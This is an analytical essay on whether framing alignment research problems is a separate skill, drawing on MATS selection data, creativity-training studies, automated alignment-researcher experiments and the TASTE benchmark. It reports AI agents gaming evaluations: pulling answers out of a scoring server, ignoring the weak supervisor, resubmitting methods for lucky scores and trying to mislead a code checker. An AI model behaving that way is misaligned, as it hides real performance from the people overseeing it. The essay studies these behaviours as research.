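composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution covered machine learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. The applicants with the highest composite scores applied to particular mentors in the last stage. Many mentors used an optional research taste test, in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. The mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted.

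In *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, MATS used AUC (area under the ROC curve) to compare the two scores for 393 people who had taken the test. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom at least one mentor's group ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom nobody ranked. For example, if the ranked applicants scored 60 and 50 and the others scored 55 and 40, the ranked applicant has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect predictor would give 1.

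Mentors had ranked 103 of the 393. The taste test had an AUC of 0.634, meaning that it scored the ranked one higher in about 63% of pairs of one ranked and one unranked. The composite's AUC was 0.624. Both did slightly better than chance, and the difference between them is far too small to matter. Yet the correlation between the two scores was only 0.03.

Two nearly uncorrelated scores that each predict the rankings should predict them better together than either does alone. In *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, MATS found that adding the taste score to the composite raised AUC from 0.624 to 0.669, though the confidence interval for the gain (−0.005 to 0.095) just includes zero. Taken at face value, the data show the weak correlation expected of a separate skill, and probably some separate predictive value.

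### Why a correlation of 0.03 does not prove independence

Nearly everyone who took the taste test had already done well on the composite. Selecting people on one score tends to lower its correlation with other scores, because the people who remain differ less on that score.

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
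| Taste | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Across all eight applicants, the correlation between composite score and taste score is 0.76, so applicants with higher composites tend to have better taste. Among E, F, G and H, the correlation is exactly zero. Someone who saw only those four would conclude that the two scores were unrelated.

Selection can change a result considerably, as it did for the composite score. In *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, MATS reported an AUC of 0.823 for all 1,683 applicants to the experimental track and 0.678 for the 791 who reached the last stage. Some of that drop was inevitable because mentors never saw the applicants below the cut.

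The table exaggerates the effect, because in it the relation between the scores vanishes completely above the cut. If the relation is equally steep throughout, statisticians can estimate the correlation R in the whole pool from the correlation r among the people selected:

R = (r/u) / √(1 − r² + r²/u²)

Here u is the spread of composites among the people selected, divided by the spread in the whole pool. If the cut halved the spread, then u = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.03 would correspond to about 0.06 in the whole pool. Allowing for chance in a sample of 393, r might be as high as 0.13, which would correspond to about 0.25. So the cut could be hiding a modest correlation, but hiding a strong one would take something more unusual. For example, MATS may have let some applicants through by special routes. If it accepted people despite weak composites because they had impressed it in other ways,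 and those people also had good taste, the correlation would fall further.

The contents of the composite are a bigger problem. Half of it is a grade for research skills, so it does not separate solving given problems from framing them. It is also a language model's grade of an application, not a test of what the applicant could do. MATS had one outside check on it, a five-hour engineering test from a mentor group that Anthropic and OpenAI ran jointly. In *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, MATS reported a correlation of 0.05 among the 87 people who finished. The composite is meant to include engineering skill, yet it was almost unrelated to that skill among strong applicants. Its lack of relation to taste is therefore unsurprising and is weak evidence about taste in particular. Comparing the taste test with the engineering test would come closer to testing premise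 4.

The taste test seems to measure something fairly consistently, since its two parts correlated at 0.64, according to MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*. It is less certain that the test measures skill at framing, because applicants judged a research direction that somebody else had proposed, which could draw on strategic taste, tactical taste or plain reading ability. MATS also flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools on the test. They averaged 64.2, almost the same as the 64.4 average of the group it labelled "exceeds expectations". If other people used the same tools without being caught, some of the high scores measured the chatbot's ability instead of the applicant's.

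The test was optional, and the people who took it had a higher average composite than those who didn't (2.68 against 2.25). Mentors also ranked more of them (26% against 11%). People who doubted their taste may have avoided the test or the mentors who asked for it.

Finally, a mentor's ranking is only a guess about who will do good research. MATS applicants take a coding test called CodeSignal. In three earlier cohorts, high scores helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings of participants' work during the programme. The taste test could likewise predict mentors' rankings but not how well people do in the programme. The 2026 cohort had no ratings yet when MATS wrote its analysis.

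Those ratings may not settle the matter either, because mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, but not on choosing or formulating problems. In *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, MATS found that a single overall impression accounted for 60–69% of the variation in the four ratings, so a mentor who likes a fellow's code probably rates everything else higher too. Applications also predict the ratings poorly. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, MATS found that they explained 8–34% of the variation, depending on the cohort, in groups of 55 to 67 people. In a fairer test of framing, fellows would write their own research questions, and judges who don't know the fellows would grade the questions.

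### Attempts to train the skill

If framing is a separate skill but can't be taught, alignment organisations may have to find people who already have it. The nearest large body of evidence is on creativity training. *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance* (Sio and Lortie-Forgues, 2024) reviews five decades of studies. On average, the trained groups scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than the others, which would put a typical trained person ahead of about 70% of untrained people. But the studies showed strong signs that researchers had published successes and left failures unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the effect to between 0.29 and 0.32, which lowers the 70% to about 62%. The median study had only 53 participants, and fewer than a tenth of the studies were large enough to detect an effect of 0.30 reliably. Training probably helps people a little on tests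 of creativity, but that is weak evidence that it would help them choose good alignment problems.

Wentworth tried to teach part of the skill in 2021 with "Framing Practicum", a series of online exercises. Each one explains a general idea and asks readers for three examples unlike any they have seen. In the exercise on stable equilibrium, readers have to find things that return to the same state after a disturbance, then consider what would move that state. Wentworth thought that much of the value of mathematics came from the questions and approximations it suggests, and that the hard part was noticing where an idea applies. Kuhn's physics students had the same difficulty with the problems at the end of a chapter, so the exercises resemble ordinary scientific training without the calculations. Readers posted examples, which shows that they could do the exercise but not whether they later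 chose better problems.

In 2022 Adam Shimi, who had wanted alignment researchers to state their definitions of "AIs" and "well-behaved", ran an incubator called Refine at Conjecture, a London AI safety company. He looked for participants whose ideas differed from those of the existing schools, and gave a handful of people about three months to develop new theoretical approaches to alignment. He ran the programme only once. In his retrospective, *What I Learned Running Refine*, he judged that it had been useful in the way that other training programmes are, but had not achieved its main aim of producing researchers with promising new approaches of their own.

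One small cohort with no comparison group can't show that the skill is unteachable. Wentworth would probably say that three months was too short, since he found no substitute for years of study when he trained people himself. Shimi may also have chosen people for unusual ideas when he needed people who could turn an idea into a question. Still, Refine is the clearest case of an alignment programme that set out to train framing and whose organiser was willing to say whether it worked.

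Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, has published a list of exercises for developing research taste. In one, a student writes down some research ideas, asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ratings that surprise her. A mentor can react to ten ideas in an hour, while testing one properly might take the student months.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind compares acquiring research taste to training a neural network. Each research decision is a prediction, and the result shows whether it was right. A student deciding what to plot next learns within minutes whether she chose well, so her tactical taste improves quickly. If she picks a poor problem, she may not find out for a year, and then she has only one example to learn from. Nanda therefore advises beginners to work first on the skills with fast feedback and to let a mentor help choose the problem.

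This gives another explanation for what Wentworth saw. Strong technical researchers may be poor at choosing problems because they have made thousands of technical decisions and only a few strategic ones. The two skills would then be separate in practice without requiring different talents, and more practice would help if the feedback was good. Olah's exercise uses a mentor's opinion as feedback in place of the result, and Wentworth's Hamming questions do the same with a grant-maker's opinion when a grant-maker judges the answers. But experienced safety researchers often disagree about which of two proposals is better, so a student could become very good at predicting her own mentor's ratings without getting better at choosing problems.

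## What automated researchers achieve on alignment problems that people have formulated

If somebody has already turned a research problem into a score, an AI agent can find out within hours whether its latest idea helped, and then try another. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies of automated alignment researchers, its name for AI agents that propose, run and revise alignment research with little human direction. In both studies the agents scored far higher than the people in the comparison, but people had chosen the problems, built the tests and decided what counted as cheating.

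### Agents on weak-to-strong supervision

In the April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the problem was to train a strong model using only the imperfect labels of a weaker one. The weak model had half a billion weights and the strong one had four billion. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Burns and colleagues had usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on predictions of this kind, so there was plenty of room for better methods.

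Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best result was a PGR of 0.23, meaning the method closed 23% of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the student's performance when trained on correct labels. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached a PGR of 0.97. The agents cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

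Each agent had an isolated workspace, the researchers' code for the older methods, and a forum for sharing results with the other agents. One agent trained the student on the half of the examples the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another kept the examples whose labels matched those of similar examples, judging similarity by the student's internal activations, and reached 0.75. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the agents' directions to fail. The researchers could still understand the methods, and said that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

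Comparing 0.97 with 0.23 somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they were effectively using the test questions to guide their search. The methods' results on other tasks are a better guide. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, about double the human result on code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

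The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. It gained half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic described this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identified it as one that had scored 0.78. They suspected that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude, and they tested only one idea. They also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with.

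Some of the agents raised their scores without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, and told the student to choose it and ignore the supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others got correct answers from the scoring server by changing their prediction for one test question and leaving the rest alone. If the PGR rose, the new prediction was right, and if it fell, the old one was. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

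The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. They disqualified the entries they caught using such tricks. They also let the agents optimise only on the chat task, because agents could solve the mathematics and coding tasks without using the weak supervisor. Part of formulating a problem is deciding which results would only look like success, and here the researchers could finish that step only after seeing what the agents did.

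### Ten failures that already had benchmarks

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the newer Claude Opus 4.8 a more practical task in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Its agents had to find ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models with two to seven billion weights. For each behaviour, the table gives the share of the gap to a perfect score that the agents' best method closed, as labelled in an earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

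| Failure | What the tests penalise | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what the model knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in material the model is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
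| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when the model does not know | 39% |
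| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The change of title narrows the claim. "Well-characterized" failures are ones for which researchers already have good tests, and the word "reliably" has gone.

For each failure the researchers chose three to five benchmarks and calculated, on each one:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that behaves well in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards has closed half of the gap. This measure resembles PGR but compares the model with a perfect score instead of a measured ceiling. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the overall score when results are uneven. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40%. A method that produces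 no improvement on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

Four AI agents first surveyed the published research on the failure. Five others then worked on it in parallel. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, then chose a method. It had to write a short paper describing the method before it saw any results from it, much as in preregistration. A separate copy of Claude checked the code against the paper and the rules. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train the model, which was scored by an evaluation program that the agent could not tamper with. The rounds continued for up to 48 hours, which was usually enough time to try 150 or more methods.

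The rules barred agents from using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's behaviour, so most methods trained the small model on its own outputs. For deception, the winning agent first asked the model neutral questions to find out what it believed. It then built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true statement or a false one, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia". It trained the model to continue from the true statement and correct the false one. Without such pairs, the model might have learned to contradict whatever it was told.

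### How far the gains carried over

Each failure also had one benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the conversation. The trained models did better on almost every failure, at every length of conversation. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

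Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on only one prompt injection benchmark, the team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. They repeated the experiment with three teams on jailbreaks, and again almost none of the gain carried over to other benchmarks. Many of the methods with the highest jailbreak scores also made the model refuse harmless requests. These methods passed only because the scores did not count such refusals, and an additional check caught them.

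The same agents could produce a fix that generalised or one that did not, depending on how people had set the problem. The researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark before deciding whether to include it. They rejected benchmarks that had wrong labels, that repeated another benchmark, or that models failed because they misunderstood the task. Chen and colleagues found it hard to predict which single benchmark would lead to a general fix, so they recommend using as many as possible.

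Even with several benchmarks, the last gains on the deception leaderboard may have improved the scores without making the model any more honest. The untrained model's Petri score was 7.5, where 10 is worst. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered it to 5.4, but the winner lowered it only to 5.7. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, and said that other explanations were possible, for example that such small models could not become much safer.

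They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, but the check was lenient. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The check used only 200 test prompts, so it could reliably detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. A developer might not accept losses of this size for a modest reduction in sycophancy. The later version of the study accordingly changed "preserving general capability" to "largely preserving".

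The deception result also depends on a definition. The main benchmark tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. The researcher with the spokesman scenarios uses nearly the same definition, but the result is little evidence about her colleague's vault problem (eliciting latent knowledge), where a model might tell supervisors what they would believe. Chen and colleagues list that problem among the tasks that are too hard to supervise for this approach to work.

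In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 was asked to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet could design training data but not new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This result is the strongest sign that the approach could matter for commercial models. However, the early version had already had some alignment training. Sonnet was also optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success, whereas Anthropic's training had to deal with more than these ten failures.

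### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people for ideas about seven of the failures. They had worked in technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to specify a training method for each idea, and they submitted 30 ideas in all. The researchers implemented each one and ran it from three random starting points.

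The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On jailbreaks, as labeled in the earlier version, the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. On deception, the agents closed 82% and one human idea closed 68%. The best human and agent methods for deception shared the central idea of training the model to give the same answers with or without pressure.

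The agents had advantages over the people, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The people could not run their ideas, look at the results and try again. That is a severe handicap when a method scores zero for missing one benchmark, because a person with a good idea and a badly chosen setting would never learn that the setting was the problem. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so some of it is luck. A team of five agents working for 6.4 hours used 32 hours of agent time, four times what a person had for one idea.

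The agents were still much cheaper. Thirty-two hours at $4 an hour cost $128, excluding graphics processors, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. An alignment team with good benchmarks would have a strong reason to start with the agents. The comparison doesn't bear on premise 4, the claim that framing problems is a separate skill, because it tested people only on problems that somebody else had framed.

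Human ideas didn't help as starting points either. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches in which the agents began from a researcher's proposal and 30 in which they chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. In a separate test on jailbreaks, the search was more varied at first when five agents each got a different human idea than when all five got the same one, but that difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the search, most attempts came from a single family of methods.

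The April study had seemed to find the opposite. When people gave each agent a different vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data, the agents improved faster and reached a higher final PGR. Without these directions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human PGR. Detailed instructions about how to work made them do worse. Vague directions may lead agents to try different ideas and leave them free to adapt, while a finished proposal gives them one more method to tune. The problems also differed. Sycophancy and jailbreaks have a large literature, and 98% of the methods that agents tried on sycophancy built on the same earlier approach.

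People wrote that literature, and all the agents in the August study could read it. Chen and colleagues therefore point out that their experiment tested whether a person needs to pick the starting idea, not whether human ideas help. When they removed the literature survey from a search on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they ran each version only once. Agents working on a failure that nobody has written about would not have this help.

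### What the monitors caught

A program that reviewed the agents' work afterwards found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the program that approved the code. Some attempts fit more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39 from their results.

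The figure is the share that the monitor detected, so the true share may be higher. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on reward might manipulate the evaluation itself. Still, the precautions seem to have improved since April, when agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server, which exposed a weakness that the researchers could then fix. In August the evaluator returned only overall scores for a trained model, and the agents never submitted answers to individual questions.

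### Research questions without a score

Opus 4.8 did far worse when people gave it a question but no score. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet published them. One team, which included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, had studied the personas that a language model can adopt and how well people can control them. The other wanted to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data.

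The teams wrote their research questions without hinting at promising approaches. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and GPUs for experiments. It had to write a paper, which one of the original authors graded like a conference submission. The paper on personas scored 2 out of 6 and the paper on tables scored 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, with a little help from people on problems such as a bug in the software that ran them. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses close to their own.

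The agents did badly at deciding what would count as evidence. They rejected their most ambitious hypotheses after small tests on data they had made up or picked by hand. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals inside its model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original study, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents repeatedly consulted AI reviewers, who raised many of the objections that the people later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither rethought its approach after the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

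The agents started with attractive claims but gave them up when the experiments failed, rather than hiding the bad results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The reviewer was interested in one minor result, that training a model on the style of harmful answers, without the harmful content, did not make it misbehave more widely.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same weaknesses. The result describes the models of mid-2026, and they plan to test newer ones, including Claude Opus 5. Only the question about personas is close to alignment.

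Both this study and the August study used Opus 4.8, so the contrast between them can't be due to the model. It may be partly due to selection. Chen and colleagues reported the best of about 150 methods, while Kirgis and colleagues judged a single paper for each question. An agent that wrote 150 papers might well produce a good one, but somebody would have to find it. A computer can use a score to find the best method in minutes, whereas an expert took days to grade each paper. The score therefore helped the agents both by giving them feedback as they worked and by making their many failures easy to discard.

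### Whether people can formulate and leave the rest to AI

Based on their results, Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods on a scale that people can't match, and people then refine those methods. Wen and colleagues hope that handing well-specified problems to agents would free researchers to work on vaguer and riskier ones. The three studies divided the work as follows.

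| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem, from people | Weak-to-strong supervision | Ten named failures | Two research questions |
| Measure of success, from people | PGR | Share of the gap closed on several benchmarks | Only a conference's general review criteria |
| Tests on new material, from people | Unfamiliar chat data, mathematics, code and a production model | Hidden benchmarks, Petri audits and larger models | None, but an expert read the paper |
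| Guards against cheating, from people | Hidden labels and disqualification | Hidden data, rules on training data and AI monitors | Inspection of code and logs |
| From the agents | Methods, code, experiments and analysis | Literature survey, methods, training data and short papers | Hypotheses, data, choice of evidence, experiments and a full paper |

In Kirgis and colleagues' study, people had partly formulated the problem by picking the phenomenon. The agents failed at the later steps of choosing a setting and saying what evidence would settle the question. If that pattern holds, a person who gives an agent an interesting question will also need to do those later steps.

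This share doesn't match the usual division between theory and experiment. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates empirical research, conceptual research and the direct work of making a particular system more aligned. He classes the design of metrics and benchmarks as conceptual because AI systems could plausibly take over the rest of empirical work without taking over this part. He says that in current practice, though, it is closely tied to experiments and "often the hardest part" of them. Conceptual work is harder to automate because it has no checkable signal of progress.

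The two Anthropic studies fit Cotton-Barratt's classification well, since the agents did nearly everything in an experimental project except design the measures. The classification also helps explain a disagreement about priorities. Someone who counts benchmarks as part of empirical research may think that alignment research is already largely automatable. Cotton-Barratt expects experiments to become automated anyway, because they need much the same abilities as research on making AI more capable. He therefore sees little need to speed this up, and more need for people to specify the measures that agents should optimize.

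The weak point of the proposed division of labor is that people can rarely finish formulating a problem before anyone works on it. Wen and colleagues had removed the shortcuts they could think of, and the agents found more. A team that handed over a benchmark and came back a week later might have received a method that picks the most common answer. People would have to keep revising the problem as agents exposed its faults.

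AI systems can also do parts of the formulation. In a Petri audit, people describe the failure and write the grading scale, but an AI model invents the scenarios. Chen and colleagues suggest going further, with a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Somebody would still have to recognise the examples as a failure. Chen and colleagues worry about dangers that are new or too rare to have a benchmark, because agents would have nothing to optimise. They also worry about failures that appear only after days of work, because each attempt would take so long to judge.

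### Errors that nobody would notice

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and his co-authors, argues that on tasks without a good test, an agent may produce a wrong answer that looks right. In Chen and colleagues' summary, flawed human judgement can let an automated researcher's mistakes through on tasks that are hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues present their own study as comparatively safe because it uses benchmarks to determine whether a fix works.

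The earlier version put this more strongly, with the phrase "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". The revision refers only to benchmarks and evaluations that people specified in advance. The change matters because people choose the benchmarks and can choose badly. If the agents had used only one test for prompt injection, they would have delivered a fix that failed two other tests.

Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers caught the agents' errors, but they were unusually well prepared. Nguyen had spent months on the same question and knew that a few failed signals proved very little. A safety team that gives an agent a question because nobody has had time to study it would not have a reviewer with that preparation.

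Some people think AI companies will have to hand over such questions anyway. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* cites Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic, who has argued that automating alignment research will be crucial to preventing disaster as AI systems become more capable. Anyone who accepts this has good reasons to automate experiments first. Researchers can check many of the results, agents could do the trial and error that takes up a lot of researchers' time, and mistakes are more likely to show up in a test. But success with experiments wouldn't by itself make the agents more reliable on questions without tests.

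Jan Leike, a co-author of the April study, has long had a larger goal. In 2023, he and Ilya Sutskever led a team at OpenAI that planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", because people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Leike still doesn't think anyone is ready to align such systems, but he considers it "much easier" to build a model that matches people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. On this view, people only need to work out how to trust that model, and can leave the harder problems to it.

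It is hard to know when to trust automated researchers' work. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that current models are "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right". Ryan Greenblatt added that reinforcement learning can discourage a model from pointing out faults in its own work, because doing so reduces its reward. High scores on the ten failures don't establish that an agent's work can be trusted, because the agent can earn them without judging whether research is sound.

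Anthropic has suggested that if agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many subjects, researchers could use those methods to train agents to judge vaguer work, such as how well someone has scoped a research project. This remains a hope, because the only attempt to use one of the agents' methods on a production model produced no clear gain. Even if it worked, people would have to check the trained agent's judgements in cases where they were unsure of their own.

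## Whether AI systems can judge and choose research problems

A team that hands its experiments to AI agents still has to decide which experiments are worth running. An AI system could help in three ways. It could judge other people's proposals, as a reviewer does. It could choose a project from a whole field, which also requires considering what everyone else is working on. Or it could formulate a problem where people have only a vague concern. A system could be good at one of these and poor at the others, just as an editor may reliably pick the better of two papers without ever having had a good idea for a paper.

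Researchers have mostly tested whether AI systems can judge research problems, because judging is the easiest ability to score. They show a model one or two proposals and compare its judgment with an answer they already have. In alignment, it isn't obvious where that answer should come from.

### How TASTE turned researchers' opinions into a benchmark

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) took its answers from working safety researchers, starting with 93 proposals that people at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute wrote for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and worked out questions that might have led to it. In one question, a team complains that its defences score well on prompt injection benchmarks but new kinds of attack keep getting through.

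Opus then wrote 80 new proposals for each of the 45 questions, and a series of filters reduced each set to three, leaving 135 proposals. Each described a problem, some research questions and a plan that two fellows could carry out in four months.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three proposals and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, whom the researcher had not talked to. Guessing would produce 50% agreement.

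| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not help overall. It raised agreement only for judgements researchers were highly confident in, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. Averaging two partners' original scores gave 57%, so the confident researchers seem to have learned something from talking that averaging would not have captured.

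For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 of the 135 proposals.

Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The estimate is rough because often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so they compared one person's score for the first with another person's score for the second. On the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full, they found 83% agreement. But four proposals appear ten times each, and without them agreement falls to about 70%. One researcher also supplied about 40% of the answers.

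### What 53% says about shared standards

An agreement rate of 53% seems to confirm premise 1, that alignment researchers lack shared standards, since 370 comparisons are too few to distinguish 53% from guessing. But agreement is a harsh measure of judgement. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers agree when they are both right or both wrong:

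agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two researchers each judge correctly with probability p, independently of each other, a p of 0.8 means they agree 68% of the time (0.64 + 0.04). Agreement of 53% corresponds to a p of about 0.62, so two researchers who are each right noticeably more often than not will agree only slightly more often than chance.

The proposals were also hard to tell apart. One model wrote all of them, several filters had already removed the worst, and 72% of the scores were 2 or 3. Narrowing the range lowers agreement for the same reason it lowered correlations among the applicants MATS had already selected.

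Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about earlier work. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they disagreed about how much weight to give importance, novelty and ease of completion. Only these last disagreements are clearly about standards, so the low agreement rate gives premise 1 some support, but less than it first appears to.

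The filters remove much of what a team would want help with. Teams need advice mainly on close calls and unfamiliar ideas, which a filter for strong confidence tends to exclude because they are likely to leave a careful reader unsure. Few teams need advice when an experienced colleague confidently rates one proposal two points below another. On 16 of the 92 pairs that remained, most of the other researchers who had a clear preference still disagreed with the benchmark's answer.

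The seed proposals were also all about AI control, model organisms or scalable oversight. A theorist such as Benson-Tilsen might reject all 135 new proposals as unlikely to address the core problems. TASTE therefore measures whether a model can judge proposals by one empirical community's standards, on questions that community had already turned into projects.

### Where the models went wrong

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released up to July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 59%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although both were among the strongest models at other kinds of work.

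Even 60% may overstate what the best model can do. With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten points, and if 19 models had guessed independently, the luckiest would probably have scored close to 60%. Fable 5 may not have been just lucky, though, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it scored 62% after the designers removed the pairs containing the four most frequent proposals.

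One fault was that models tended to reward proposals for answering the question. The instructions told researchers and models to ignore this, because every proposal answered its question well enough. Fable 5 picked the right proposal 69% of the time when the two came from different questions, but only 31% of the time, worse than chance, when they came from the same question. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points across five leading models, though there were only 18 such pairs. Models are trained to follow instructions closely, and a model that rewards a proposal for doing so may overlook a better one that takes the question in a new direction.

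Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points.

The designers also had five models rate which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The importance ratings closely matched the models' own choices but were almost unrelated to the researchers' choices. Researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated as more novel, but the models gave novelty hardly any weight when they chose. The models evidently had some of the information they needed to match the researchers' choices but did not use it.

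Showing the models examples of the researchers' scores and comments had mixed effects. With the examples and the instructions, Kimi K3 reached 66%, while Opus 5 fell to 41%. The models often inferred crude rules from the examples, such as that a particular researcher gives lower scores to projects that rely on synthetic data. A model could use such a rule to predict that researcher's scores without learning why synthetic data might be a weakness.

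### Objections to the comparison with people

Readers objected to comparing the models' 60% with the researchers' 77%, because the researchers had discussed their scores with a colleague and the models had no one to discuss theirs with. People agreed with outsiders more often than chance only after such a discussion. One reader suggested concluding only that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. The designers saw the value of this wording but thought that a capable model should be able to use extra reasoning in place of a partner. Fable 5's improvement supports their view, though it was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when it compared proposals and when it scored them one at a time.

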